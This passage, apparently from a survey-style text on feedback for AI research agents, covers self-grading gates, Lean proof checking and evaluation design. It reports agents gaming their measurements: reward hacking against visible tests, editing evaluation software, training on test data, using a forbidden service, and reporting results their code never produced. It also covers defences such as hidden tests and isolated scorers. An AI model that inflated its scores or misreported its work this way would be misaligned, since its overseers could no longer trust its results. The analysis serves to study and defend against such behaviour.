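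The gap between a model's score and real quality also appears in writing. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 both revise and grade 23 college application essays over five rounds. Human readers scored every version using the same criteria. The two sets of scores started close together, but GPT-3.5's rose well above the human ones, which fell in the last round. Both sets kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. The growing gap is an example of reward hacking, or raising a score without achieving what it was meant to measure. The term usually refers to a model in training, but here the reward hacking happened within a conversation.

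A separate copy of GPT-3.5, which saw each essay without the conversation around it, gave scores close to the human ones. The gap between the judge's scores and the human ones was also no longer statistically significant when the author and the judge saw different amounts of the earlier conversation. Sharing the conversation therefore seems to have made GPT-3.5 a worse judge. Pan and colleagues suggest that the author and the judge fall for the same shortcuts because they are the same model, but that can't be the full explanation, because the separate copy was the same model too. The problem was milder with GPT-4, and the human scores for its essays were still rising towards the end.

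Starting a fresh conversation is therefore an easy precaution, but it isn't enough. In the translation experiment, the models saw only the latest draft or critique at each step, and they still overrated their work more with every round. Keeping only the rewrites they scored higher was enough to cause this.

Reward hacking can also happen when the score comes from running code, if that score doesn't measure the right thing. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) includes earlier experiments in which agents repeatedly optimised programs against a measured score. The score rose without any gain on the real task in 73.8% of attempts to speed up code for graphics processors and 46.8% of attempts to improve algorithms.

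### How accepted errors become premises

Errors become more likely to matter as a project goes on. If an agent has a 10% chance of accepting a wrong result in each trial, the chance that it has accepted at least one is 52% by the seventh trial and 88% by the twentieth. Each wrong result can then affect later trials through the conversation, the agent's notes and the work it builds on.

The first of these may matter less for newer models. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) finds that models made more errors in a long series of simple steps when the conversation contained their earlier errors. Asking them to check their work did not fully solve the problem, but showing them less of the history helped. But *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) notes that the effect disappeared in the same experiments when models reasoned before answering. The task was to look up and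 add numbers, so a reasoning model may still be misled by an earlier mistake that is harder to spot.

Notes outlast a conversation, and an error in them can persist even after the agent deletes the original note. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe how this happens in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. An agent draws a wrong rule from one task, stores it, and follows it in the next task, so the record of that task contains the mistaken actions. When the agent later searches its records for lessons, it finds many examples of itself acting on the rule and may write the same rule again.

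Wang and colleagues compared agents that could consult only the raw records of earlier tasks with agents that could also consult their own stored rules. They tested three models on simulated household chores, online shopping and school science. Adding the rules lowered the success rate in seven of the nine combinations. With the Qwen model on the science tasks, for example, it fell from 43.8% to 36.3%. This is good evidence that self-written rules can do more harm than good, but the evidence that errors reproduce through the records is only a correlation between earlier and later rules.

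A quick test of each note doesn't stop errors from building up. In *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026), the agent wrote a lesson after each task, and errors accumulated even when the lessons improved performance on the tasks they came from. Broad lessons did the most damage on other tasks. If an agent finds in one experiment that a smaller learning rate helps, it will do less harm by recording the finding with the model and dataset than by recording it as a general rule.

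Self-grading makes this worse, because the agent can use its own scores to choose which past work to trust. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that have no correct answers to check against. They grade their own attempts, store them and later use them as precedents. An attempt with an undeservedly high grade can then serve as a model for new attempts, which the same agent will grade.

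A few bad records can do damage. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) reports that a driving agent's performance dropped rapidly within 500 runs after researchers added errors to its initial memory, even though the memory did not change afterward. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, calls self-reinforcing error the central risk of this kind of memory and notes that the potential damage grows the longer the agent runs.

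Errors also spread through the research itself. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 100 research tasks to eight combinations of models and agent software, and sorted the failures in the 800 attempts into 45 patterns. Some agents reported results that their own code had not produced. The researchers conclude that the common weakness was failing to check claims against findings and revise those that did not hold up. They found this weakness in every combination, including those with the strongest models tested. A model did most of the labelling and agreed fairly well with human experts, but the researchers are less confident in the labels about the agents' judgement.

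An agent may also persist with an approach after results count against it. In the two case studies of *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), experts found the agents' initial hypotheses cogent and interesting. When experiments contradicted those hypotheses, the agents struggled to find a new approach or return to an earlier point. If an agent has built ten trials on a wrong result, it still has to repair that later work after finding the error.

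### One agent under three gates

*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) is the most direct test of self-grading in a loop. It began with a real website that an agent had been running for about six weeks. The agent judged each cycle of its work by whether that cycle had produced a new way of analysing the problem, and it accepted all 57 cycles it evaluated. Over the same period, visits, sign-ups and payments were zero or flat. The agent noticed this, but it could count the observation as new analysis and therefore as progress.

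This was one uncontrolled case, so Park and Choi built an experiment around a similar task. An agent edited a web page and its sign-up process to get as many sign-ups as possible. A simulator calculated the number of sign-ups from four features: whether the page had a clear sign-up button, how large the button was, how many steps the process had and how long the text was. The same simulated visitors returned in every trial of a run, so any change in the count came from a change to the page, not from the random variation found in real measurements. Before each run, Park and Choi checked that the agent could not access the simulator.

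The agent, its tools and the task stayed the same, and only the gate changed:

- Under the first gate, the agent's own verdict decided. The gate accepted any edit that the agent justified as an improvement.
- Under the second, a stronger model read the full files, the exact changes, the agent's summary and its own past verdicts. Its instructions told it to demand evidence, to reject by default and to beware of decorative edits that make a page heavier.
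- Under the third, the simulator counted sign-ups, and the gate accepted an edit only if the count rose.

After a rejection, the page returned to its last accepted version. Each gate had three runs of six trials, for a total of 54 trials. The agent claimed an improvement in every trial, but 56% brought none. It had been told to raise sign-ups, so it unsurprisingly described each edit as a way to do so. Because it claimed an improvement every time, its claims contained no information about which edits worked.

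| Gate | Edits accepted | Accepted edits that lowered sign-ups | Average peak | Average final count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own verdict | 18 of 18 | 56% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Stronger model | 9 of 18 | 44% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Measured sign-ups | 8 of 18 | 0% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The page started with an average of 33.3 sign-ups, and every gate ended well above that. The gate in the last row accepts only increases, so its zero is guaranteed and its final count always equals its peak. The informative results are the error rates of the other two gates and the differences in the final counts.

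One run in which the agent judged its own progress shows how the losses happened. The page began with 33 sign-ups. The agent raised the count to 47 by removing two steps from the process, to 95 by rewriting the page with a clearer headline and button, and to 104 by removing a verification step. Its claims were right up to this point.

The agent next added text about the product's popularity, which reduced sign-ups by six. An email field on the front page lowered them by one more, and a customer's testimonial by another six. The run ended at 91. The agent's record showed six improvements in a row, although the last three changes had undone part of the gain from the first three. The agent had used up the big, obvious improvements, and its remaining ideas sounded just as good but did not work.

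#### Why a selective judge still let harm through

The stronger model was more selective. It accepted four of the ten harmful edits it saw, a rate of 0.40, and five of the eight helpful ones, a rate of 0.63. Bayes' rule combines these rates with the share of edits that were harmful to begin with, which was 10 of 18, or 0.56:

P(harmful | accepted) = (0.40 × 0.56) / (0.40 × 0.56 + 0.63 × 0.44) ≈ 0.44

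The judge therefore reduced the share of harmful edits only from 56% to 44%. To reduce it to 5% while still accepting 63% of the helpful edits, it would have had to accept no more than about 3% of the harmful ones. The result also depends on what the agent proposes, so a judge that works well early in a project can fail later even if its accuracy doesn't change. If 80% of the proposed edits were harmful, as could easily happen once the obvious improvements have been made, 72% of the edits the same judge accepted would be harmful.

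These rates come from 18 decisions. A judge that accepted nine of the 18 edits at random would do at least as well about 32% of the time, so the experiment doesn't show that the stronger model was better than chance. Three runs per gate are also too few to rank the gates by final count, which varied from 92 to 130 under the measured gate alone.

The judge's mistakes were reasonable. It approved a new banner with a list of benefits as a clean change that would make signing up easier, but sign-ups fell by 23 because the page had become heavier. It also suspected two rewrites of having broken links and rejected them, though they would have added 15 and 16 sign-ups. The judge could work out the page's size from the files, but the files didn't show how strongly the simulated visitors would react to it.

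#### When the judge could see the goal

To test whether missing information was the cause, Park and Choi gave the same judge a task with a visible goal. The page had to contain a form, an email field and a submit button, the process had to have exactly three steps, and the text had to be between 40 and 80 words long. This time the judge accepted every edit that met another requirement and rejected the rest. When the agent judged its own edits, 50% of those it accepted still achieved nothing.

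This supports Park and Choi's view that a judge's access to the relevant facts can matter more than its general ability. The comparison isn't perfect, since counting words is easier than predicting how visitors behave. The judge's errors in the control task also had no effect, while those in the main task lost sign-ups. How a designer presents the evidence to a judge can also matter. In an earlier version of the experiment, 17% of the edits that the judge accepted in the control task were useless. The rate fell to zero after Park and Choi stopped cutting the judge's input short and showed it the exact changes and its past verdicts.

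Another variant tested whether the agent had benefited from seeing the sign-up numbers. The measured gate normally reported the new count and the change, but in this version it returned only whether it had accepted the edit. The final count averaged 110.0 without the numbers and 113.0 with them, and the individual runs overlapped. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from rejecting bad edits. An early version that left rejected edits in place also supports this, since its final counts did not differ clearly between the gates.

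#### How far the result carries

Park and Choi's draft plan counted an accepted edit as an error only if it had exactly zero effect. In the main task, every useless edit that the first two gates accepted had lowered the number of sign-ups, so under that definition all three gates had an error rate of zero. The amended definition also counts losses, which is more sensible because losing sign-ups is worse than gaining none. Park and Choi report both versions, but they had not finalised the plan before they collected the data, so the experiment is exploratory.

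The simulated visitors are a larger limitation. Park and Choi chose how strongly the visitors react to each feature, and with different settings the judge might have done much better or worse. They accept that the 44% applies only to their simulator. To support the general pattern, they cite research on real websites, where by some reports about two thirds of the ideas that experts found plausible failed to improve the measured outcome. They also tested only one agent model and one stronger judge, so they can't rule out that a judge with better knowledge of web design would have made fewer mistakes.

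The sign-up count also had a weakness. In one trial, the agent removed the step in which visitors confirm their email address. The judge rejected the edit on the grounds that it would only produce more unverified sign-ups. Park and Choi counted the rejection as an error because the edit would have raised the count by seven, but for a real business the judge may well have been right.

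## Choosing and protecting the outside signal

The measured gate in Park and Choi's experiment rejected every edit that lowered sign-ups, but it would have accepted one that filled the site with unverified users. A designer who relies on external feedback still has to choose what to measure and stop the agent from raising that measurement in ways that defeat its purpose.

### Comparing the signals

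A research agent can measure its work in several ways. It can run a program to see whether it crashes, or compare the program's output with an expected answer. It can submit a mathematical proof to a proof checker, a program that verifies each step. It can score its work on held-out data, which the designer keeps from the agent and uses only to check the agent's final choices. It can also try an idea in a simulator or laboratory. The table gives typical properties of each method, though individual cases vary widely.

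| Signal | Cost | Delay | Noise | How much of the goal it covers | What a failure reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running the program | Very low | Seconds to minutes | Usually none | Only whether the program runs | An error message, often with a line number |
| Tests | Low | Seconds to minutes | Little | The cases that somebody thought to test | A counterexample: an input that gives the wrong output |
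| Proof checker | Low to run, but the formal proof takes work to write | Seconds to hours | None | The whole formal statement, if it matches the intended theorem | The step that does not follow |
| Score on held-out data | Moderate, often a full training run | Minutes to days | Moderate | Performance on similar data | A number |
| Simulator | Low to moderate | Seconds to days | None, or as much as the designer adds | Only the effects in the model | A number, and often the simulated events behind it |
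| Laboratory experiment | High | Hours to months | Often high | The real system, under laboratory conditions | A measurement that several causes might explain |

The last column shows how much information each signal gives the agent for internal reflection. If a program fails a test, the agent can trace the input through the code, but if a held-out score falls from 81% to 79%, it has to guess the cause. Designers can often make a score more informative by breaking it down, for example by reporting accuracy for each type of question. Control checks make the result of a laboratory experiment more informative in the same way, and they exposed the problem in the diamond study.

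No signal is best in every column, so it makes sense to screen proposals with a signal that takes few resources and confirm those that pass with one that takes more. *EvalResearchBench* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) mentions one such system, AlphaEvolve, which improves programs against a scoring function that the user supplies. The user can add a series of tests to reject poor candidates early.

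Suppose a screening test costs $1 and a full experiment costs $100. Screening 100 proposals and running the best ten costs $1,100, while running them all costs $10,000. But the screen may discard good proposals, and the agent will never find out because it never runs them. Running a few rejected proposals in full is a cheap way to estimate how often this happens.

### Proof checking in mathematics

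Mathematics has the best combination of reliable and easily obtained feedback. Lean is a programming language in which people and models can write definitions, theorems and proofs. Its kernel, a small core program, checks the proofs, and a proof with a faulty step does not compile. The lenient critics in the previous sections approved many wrong answers, but a proof checker accepts practically none. An agent can therefore produce a hundred bad proofs for every good one and still end up with only good ones.

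On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, covering 372 mathematics problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, note that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so roughly 9% led to a manuscript. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues put the cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000. At that price, the time of mathematicians who can check the results is scarcer than the computing needed to produce them.

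A computer can do some of that checking. Around 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide from a blog on formal mathematics. Leech and colleagues report that 42% had a complete Lean proof.

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). None of the three had a formal proof, according to Xena. If OpenAI had tried to write the argument in Lean, the wrong sign would have stopped the proof from compiling.

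The episode illustrates the value of proof checking but is weak statistical evidence of it. The three withdrawals had a single cause, and more than half of the manuscripts had no Lean code, so one error would probably have occurred in the unchecked papers anyway. Leech and colleagues also count 14 proofs that needed repairs, which they consider normal for research at this level.

#### What a checked proof leaves open

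Lean establishes that a proof is valid for the formal statement, but somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement is the intended theorem. Xena illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns positive whole numbers. A careless Lean version states that, for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3,

aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

Natural numbers in Lean include zero, so a = b = c = 0 makes this version false. The mistake is harmless in practice because nobody can prove a false statement. A more dangerous mistake would make the statement true but much easier to prove than the real theorem. A proof of it would compile, and the agent would record a success.

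The code sometimes does not match the paper. OpenAI's release included Lean code for 290 results, and for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed the code covered every main theorem. By mid-November, nobody had systematically checked the release for mismatches, although Xena gives no reason to expect such checks would fail.

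Some formal statements are much easier to check than others. The release includes a 199-page proof about the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. Leech and colleagues note that the proof's formal statement is nine lines long and uses a standard library's definition of the function, so a specialist can read it quickly. By contrast, the company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the building blocks of symmetry, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the catalogue's exceptional cases.

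Running the checker usually takes little computing power, but not always. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines, and Xena reports that compiling it was possible only after Anthropic provided a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The checker can also contain mistakes. Lean has had a soundness bug, which can let a false proof through. Its chief architect, de Moura (2026), points out in *Lean* that users can export proofs and check them independently.

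The safest arrangement for a research agent is to fix the formal statement before the agent starts and let it write only the proof. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes a different arrangement in Axiom's tool, AxiomProver. Researchers give it a problem in ordinary language, it translates the problem into Lean and proves it, and a separate checker verifies every step. The checker provides external feedback on the proof, but the agent does the translation itself, so a valid proof of a mistranslated problem would still pass. Tests that an agent writes for its own code have the same weakness. A person can remove most of it here by reading the translated statement.

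### Biomedicine and slow feedback

In biomedicine, an agent has to learn from feedback that Zitnik describes as sparse, delayed and noisy, over periods of days to months. If each experiment takes two weeks and the agent runs one at a time, it completes 26 trials in a year. If it had the same 9% success rate as OpenAI's mathematics model, two or three of those trials would succeed.

Delay also lets errors spread. Suppose a result takes four weeks to arrive and the agent starts a new experiment every week, each assuming the previous one will succeed. By the time it learns the first experiment failed, it has three more under way that rest on the same mistake. An agent facing long delays should therefore run experiments that don't depend on pending results while it waits.

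A biomedical result may also fit several explanations. If a compound kills cancer cells in a dish, it may be attacking something specific to cancer or poisoning every cell. Adding healthy cells to the same experiment is much easier than running a second experiment weeks later. The agent can spot such additions by working out beforehand what every plausible outcome would mean. Because of noise, one measurement may also not be enough to decide whether to keep a change.

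Screening with computational tools can save laboratory time here, but a bad screen does more damage, because an agent with 26 trials a year can spare few of them to check what the screen rejected. In Zitnik's proposal, scientists choose the experiments, while the AI system keeps reviewing hypotheses against the results and records which hypothesis led to which result.

### Good measurements of the wrong thing

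An accurate measurement can still miss the goal. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten hours on one graphics processor to train a small language model to do well on a given benchmark, or standard set of test questions. One agent trained Google's Gemma 3 4B to score 89% on a benchmark for function calling (writing correct commands for other software), while Google's own trained version scored 67%.

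The agent's model was better at the benchmark, but the agent had trained it for that benchmark alone, while Google had trained its version for general use. If the aim was a generally useful model, the 89% is not evidence that the agent did better than Google.

A score can rise for a more trivial reason than the designer assumes. Across all the benchmarks in the study, the untrained models averaged 7.5% and the best agent raised this to 23.2%. But the untrained models scored 18.1% when their prompts included a few worked examples, because many of their failures came from answering in the wrong format. About two thirds of the best agent's gain was therefore available without any training. Comparing every result with the simplest method that might produce the same score would reveal this. The principal investigator in the diamond study made a similar comparison between the new law and simple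 interpolation.

Software tests tend to miss failures that appear only when parts of a program work together. Zhao and colleagues measured this with SpecBench, a set of 30 programming tasks that range from a small file reader to an operating system. The agent gets a written specification and visible tests that each check one feature. A second set of tests, hidden from the agent, checks the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests might check filtering, joining and grouping one at a time, and a hidden test might require all three in one query. The hidden tests add no new requirements, and a reference program for each task passes both sets.

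The gap is the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed:

Δ = s_visible − s_hidden

Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, but the hidden scores varied greatly. On tasks of less than 10,000 lines of code, the largest gap between visible and hidden scores was 21 percentage points. On tasks of more than 25,000 lines, it reached 100 points, meaning a program passed every visible test and failed every hidden one. The gap at the 90th percentile, which only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in code size. Size predicted the gap only roughly (R² = 0.21).

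Zhao and colleagues attribute the trend to the number of ways features can interact. Ten features form 45 pairs, and 100 features form 4,950. Having fewer tests relative to program size may also have contributed. The short tasks averaged 53 visible tests and the long ones 54, although the long programs were about nine times as large. A designer who lets an agent build a larger program will probably need more tests, especially ones that combine features.

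Zhao and colleagues tried three ways of searching for better programs, and more computing did not close the gap under any of them. With the agent Claude Code, the gap was between 43 and 48 points for all three methods. With Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, it was largest when the search always kept the program with the best visible score. A gate that relies on an incomplete measurement can thus keep exactly the programs that exploit what the measurement omits.

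They call the whole gap reward hacking, which uses the term broadly. Some agents did deliberately exploit the tests, but others probably built features that did not work together and had no failing test to alert them. Both problems mislead the developer into thinking the work succeeded, but they need different remedies. Better tests would help an agent that overlooked something, while an agent that exploits its tests may exploit the new ones too.

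### Agents that design their own evaluations

Good measurements take a lot of work to design, so it would help if agents could design them too. An agent that improves AI systems would eventually need to, because existing benchmarks are slow and expensive to run after every change. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey of such systems, names the quality of feedback and independent validation among the main constraints on them.

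Zhang and colleagues tested this ability directly with EvalResearchBench. They asked agents to build a compact evaluation that scored language models the same way as 14 established benchmarks, which covered coding, professional work and reasoning. Each agent had three hours, $100 for its own reasoning and $100 for trying questions on models. It could reuse existing questions or write new ones, but had to submit at least 100, with a program to grade them.

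While designing its evaluation, the agent could test four language models and see their scores on six benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues withheld nine other models and eight other benchmarks. They then froze each evaluation, ran it on all 13 models and compared the results with the models' scores on all 14 benchmarks.

They used two measures. Pairwise agreement is the share of pairs of models that the evaluation puts in the same order as the benchmark. Guessing would give 50%. The benchmarks themselves disagree about some pairs, which limits any evaluation to about 91%. The other measure, called Score, also takes into account whether the numbers match:

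Score = 100 × 2 Cov(x, y) / [Var(x) + Var(y) + (x̄ − ȳ)²]

Here x is a model's result on the agent's evaluation, y is its result on the benchmark, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages. The Score is 100 if the evaluation's results match the benchmark's exactly, and zero if the evaluation gives every model the same result. An evaluation that ranks the models correctly but rates them all 30 points too high would have perfect pairwise agreement but a much lower Score.

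Of the nine agents, the one using Claude Fable 5 built an evaluation that ran out of its $120 budget before testing every model, leaving 19 of 39 results missing. The table shows the other eight agents and, for comparison, 120 questions that Zhang and colleagues drew at random from public sources, with fixed numbers from each source.

| Designer of the evaluation | Score, visible benchmarks | Score, hidden benchmarks | Pairwise agreement, all benchmarks |
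|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 21.0 | 24.2 | 69.5% |
| Grok 4.7 | 17.8 | 26.1 | 74.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 23.4 | 20.9 | 67.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.9 | 24.7 | 64.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 16.6 | 19.1 | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.1 | 16.9 | 63.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 13.2 | 15.1 | 64.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 10.8 | 10.3 | 63.5% |
| Random public questions | 9.3 | 16.0 | 68.3% |

The random questions did surprisingly well. Zhang and colleagues could compare them with the agents' evaluations on 12 of the 13 models. On those models, seven of the eight agents had a better Score than the random questions, but only four had better pairwise agreement. The baseline required some human skill, since people chose the sources and wrote the graders, but it took no experimentation, so a designer can produce one with very little effort.

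Success on the visible benchmarks did not reliably carry over to the hidden ones. Fable 5.1 had the highest Score on the visible benchmarks but came fourth on the hidden ones. Small differences in the table mean little because each agent had one attempt and there were only 13 models to compare.

Even the best pairwise agreement would let a lot of harm through a gate. Suppose that the evaluation correctly orders the old and new versions 75% of the time and that only a fifth of the proposed changes are improvements, while the rest make things worse. By the same calculation as for Park and Choi's judge, the harmful share of the accepted changes would be

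(0.8 × 0.25) / (0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.75) ≈ 57%

At the 91% ceiling it would be about 28%. The real figure could well be worse than 57%, because the 13 models differed greatly in ability, whereas a research agent often has to compare two nearly identical versions of a program.

#### Where the agents' designs went wrong

By trying out their questions, the agents caught and fixed some of their own mistakes, including incorrect answers and instructions that did not match the grading rules. But DeepSeek favoured short questions that were easy to grade, and in coding and professional work the models' scores clustered near the top of the scale. Even a perfectly accurate grader can be useless for choosing between models on such questions.

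Grok adjusted the weights of its questions until the results matched the visible models. In professional work, six of its 20 questions received nearly all the weight. When Zhang and colleagues weighted every question equally, the Score improved substantially in coding and professional work, and pairwise agreement hardly changed. Grok's questions were useful, but fitting their weights to a few models made them less effective.

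Grok's evaluation also had the highest pairwise agreement and the lowest recorded running cost, so a good evaluation need not be expensive. It used short coding and numerical questions that a program could grade. Fable 5.1 submitted a similar number of questions but asked for long professional documents, which cost more to produce and needed a language model to grade.

Zhang and colleagues judged all these agents against outside benchmarks, which gave the agents an incentive to be accurate. An agent that writes the evaluation for its own research has an incentive to make it easy. Even without that incentive, it may leave out cases it overlooked in the research. If an agent must design its own evaluation, the agent's developer should freeze the evaluation before the research begins and periodically compare it with an established benchmark or a human assessment.

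### How often agents exploit their evaluators

Some agents break explicit rules to raise their scores. Rank and colleagues prohibited agents from training on the test questions, changing the evaluation software or submitting a different model from the one provided. A language model inspected each run's code and data for violations. In an extended evaluation with models from late 2025 and early 2026, it found 23 cases of contamination (test material in the training data) across five agents.

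Claude Opus 4.6 accounted for 12 of the 23 violations, or about 14% of its 84 runs. It also had the highest average score, 23.2%. Rank and colleagues' results give only limited support for the link they see between ability and rule-breaking, since Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 21.6% and had no violations. Zhao and colleagues found that stronger models had smaller gaps between visible and hidden tests. It seems safer to conclude that agents vary a lot and that a high score does not guarantee good conduct.

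The 14% figure is based only on what the inspecting model reported, and that model can miss violations or report false ones. It is also narrower than the previous section's rates for optimised programs, which included attempts where the agent broke no rule. None of these figures is a general rate of cheating, since each depends on the task, the instructions and how easy the evaluator is to exploit.

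Agents generally kept track of the rules. Rank and colleagues found many notes in which agents restated the rule against using test data. But one agent, about two and a half hours into a run, noted that it was not allowed to generate training data with a particular online service, then used the service anyway at around the seventh hour, after several failed attempts at training. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of the model's context by then.

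Other violations may have been mistakes. One public dataset labelled its test questions as training data, and an agent repeatedly trained on them. Deliberate and accidental violations inflate the score in the same way, so the safeguards have to guard against both.

### Separating the agent from its scorer

The most basic safeguard is to prevent the agent from editing the scorer. In an early version of PostTrainBench, one agent changed the evaluation software to inflate its score. Rank and colleagues responded with clearer instructions and the inspecting model. File permissions would be more reliable, because they still apply when the agent forgets an instruction. Similarly, if the agent shouldn't use an outside service, the designer should withhold the password rather than rely on a warning.

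The scorer should also run outside the agent's code. If the agent's training program calculates its own accuracy, the agent can change the result without touching any code labeled as an evaluator. It might raise the reported accuracy by removing some difficult examples because they look like errors. The agent should instead submit a finished product, such as a trained model or a file of predictions, for a separate program to score in a clean environment. PostTrainBench scores the submitted model, and EvalResearchBench freezes each evaluation before running it. Xena took a similar precaution with Anthropic's Lean code, compiling it first in an isolated environment because unfamiliar code could delete files.

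These measures protect the score from tampering, but they don't help when the score leaves out part of the goal. To catch such gaps, the designer needs a second measurement that the agent never sees. It should test the goal in a different way, as SpecBench's hidden tests do by combining features, because more questions of the same kind would mostly miss what the visible test misses.

*BAITBENCH* (2026) describes three ways information about test data can reach a model. Samples from the same source may be in both the training and test data, as when a medical dataset includes several scans from one patient. Some test samples may be near-copies of training samples. The agent may also consult the held-out data so often that it adapts to them. Splitting the data by patient, laboratory or document prevents most of the overlap from shared sources, and searching for close matches can find the near-copies.

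The third kind of leak can be prevented only by limiting the feedback the agent gets from the hidden data. An accept-or-reject verdict carries at most one bit of information about that data, while a score with 1,000 possible values can carry about ten. Over 20 trials, the agent could receive up to 20 bits from verdicts or about 200 from scores. Withholding the scores may not hurt performance much, since Park and Choi's agent did about as well with verdicts alone. A reasonable compromise is to give the agent detailed results from the visible tests, so that it can diagnose failures, and to use the hidden measurement only for occasional checks.

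If the visible score keeps rising while the hidden one stays flat, the designer should stop the loop and find out why. Showing the agent the hidden failures might help it repair the current version, but those tests would no longer be hidden, so the designer would need new ones for the next check. For a sign-up page like the one in Park and Choi's experiment, the visible score could be the number of sign-ups, and the hidden score could be the number of people who confirm their address and still use the site a month later. The hidden score would take too long to judge every edit, but it would show whether the agent was collecting unverified addresses.

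## Turning a failed experiment into a diagnosis and a next step

Detailed test results help a research agent only if it works out what went wrong and changes the right thing. The evaluator reports the failure, but the critic usually has to find the cause. Most research agents do this with some version of the Reflexion procedure, in which the agent writes itself a short lesson after each failed attempt.

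### One lesson per failure

In outline, Reflexion works like this:

```
lessons = empty list
repeat until the budget runs out:
    attempt = actor(task, lessons)
    outcome = evaluator(attempt)
    if outcome is a pass:
        return attempt
    lesson  = reflect(attempt, outcome, lessons)
    add lesson to lessons and keep only the latest few
```

The outcome is often just a pass or a fail, so in the `reflect` step the agent has to work out the cause from the record of the attempt.

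In the household game described earlier, the agent often believed it had picked up an object when it had not, and then took many actions that depended on having it. A useful lesson must identify that early mistake rather than the later actions that failed because of it. Shinn and colleagues call the problem of tracing an outcome to the step that caused it "credit assignment", a term from reinforcement learning.

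In the game, the cause is always some action the agent took, but in research it may be the idea, the experiment or the code. Suppose an agent is testing whether a new training penalty makes a classifier more accurate. It tries five strengths of the penalty and gets 81.2% every time. The penalty may not work. The test examples may be too easy or too hard to show a difference. Or the code may never pass the penalty to the training routine, so that the agent has run the same experiment five times. The agent should drop the idea in the first case, choose a better test in the second and fix the code in the third.

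A single written lesson commits the agent to one of these causes. If the evidence makes a bug 40% likely, a poor test 35% and a bad idea 25%, an agent that acts on the most likely cause will be wrong 60% of the time, and its lesson won't mention the alternatives. In practice it may do worse, because the first explanation that comes to mind is often the easiest to act on. The agent may then keep adjusting settings in an experiment that could never have worked, or abandon the project and lose what it had learned.

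### How SAGE chooses a repair

*One Reflection Is Not Enough* (Ma, Chu and colleagues, 2026) presents SAGE, a research agent built to avoid this early commitment. SAGE draws on what John Platt called "strong inference" in 1964, in which a scientist lists rival explanations and looks for evidence that separates them.

One of SAGE's test topics, ML20, compared five classical methods for forecasting seasonal data. The first program had no entry point to start the experiment, so it produced no measurements. SAGE sends all such runs to a separate repair path, which fixes the code and runs it again. Rival explanations would add little here, because an experiment that never ran isn't evidence against the hypothesis.

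The repaired program produced numbers, but they were implausible. One of its measures was the mean absolute scaled error, or MASE:

MASE = average error of the forecast / average error of repeating last season's value

A MASE of 1 means the method does no better than copying last season's value. The program reported values of 23 and 49, which would make established forecasting methods dozens of times worse than copying. An agent that believed these numbers might spend many trials tuning the forecasters. But the program had calculated the MASE denominator wrongly, so tuning would not have fixed the problem.

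#### Describing the run in numbers

When a run produces measurements but falls short, SAGE first summarises how the main score has changed over successive refinements. Let M₀ be the starting score and Mₜ the score after refinement t, with the sign reversed where necessary so that higher is always better. The gain from each refinement is gₜ = Mₜ − Mₜ₋₁. SAGE then calculates a decay D and a slope S:

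D = 1 − g_last / max(ε, g_first)

S = Σ(t − t̄)(Mₜ − M̄) / Σ(t − t̄)²

Here g_first and g_last are the first and last positive gains, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If no refinement brought a gain, D is 1. The sums run over the refinements and leave out the starting score, and t̄ and M̄ are averages. S is the slope of the line that best fits the scores.

Suppose the score starts at 60 and three refinements take it to 68, 70 and 70.5. The gains are 8, 2 and 0.5, so D = 1 − 0.5/8 ≈ 0.94, and the slope is 1.25 points per refinement. The score is still rising, but the gains have shrunk to almost nothing. The table compares this run with three other invented ones.

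| Scores | D | S | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 68, 70, 70.5 | 0.94 | 1.25 | Gains are shrinking |
| 60, 60, 60, 60 | 1 | 0 | Nothing has any effect |
| 60, 68, 61, 69 | 0 | 0.5 | The score is unstable |
| 60, 68, 68, 68 | 0 | 0 | One gain, then a plateau |

D alone can mislead. In the last row, the first gain is also the last, so D is zero, which suggests steady progress. SAGE therefore also reports how much the score varies between runs and how far it is from the target. Even together, these figures can't distinguish a method that has reached its limit from code that ignores its settings, since both give a flat line. The model also needs SAGE's summary of the code and logs to tell them apart.

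#### Rival explanations and a separate critic

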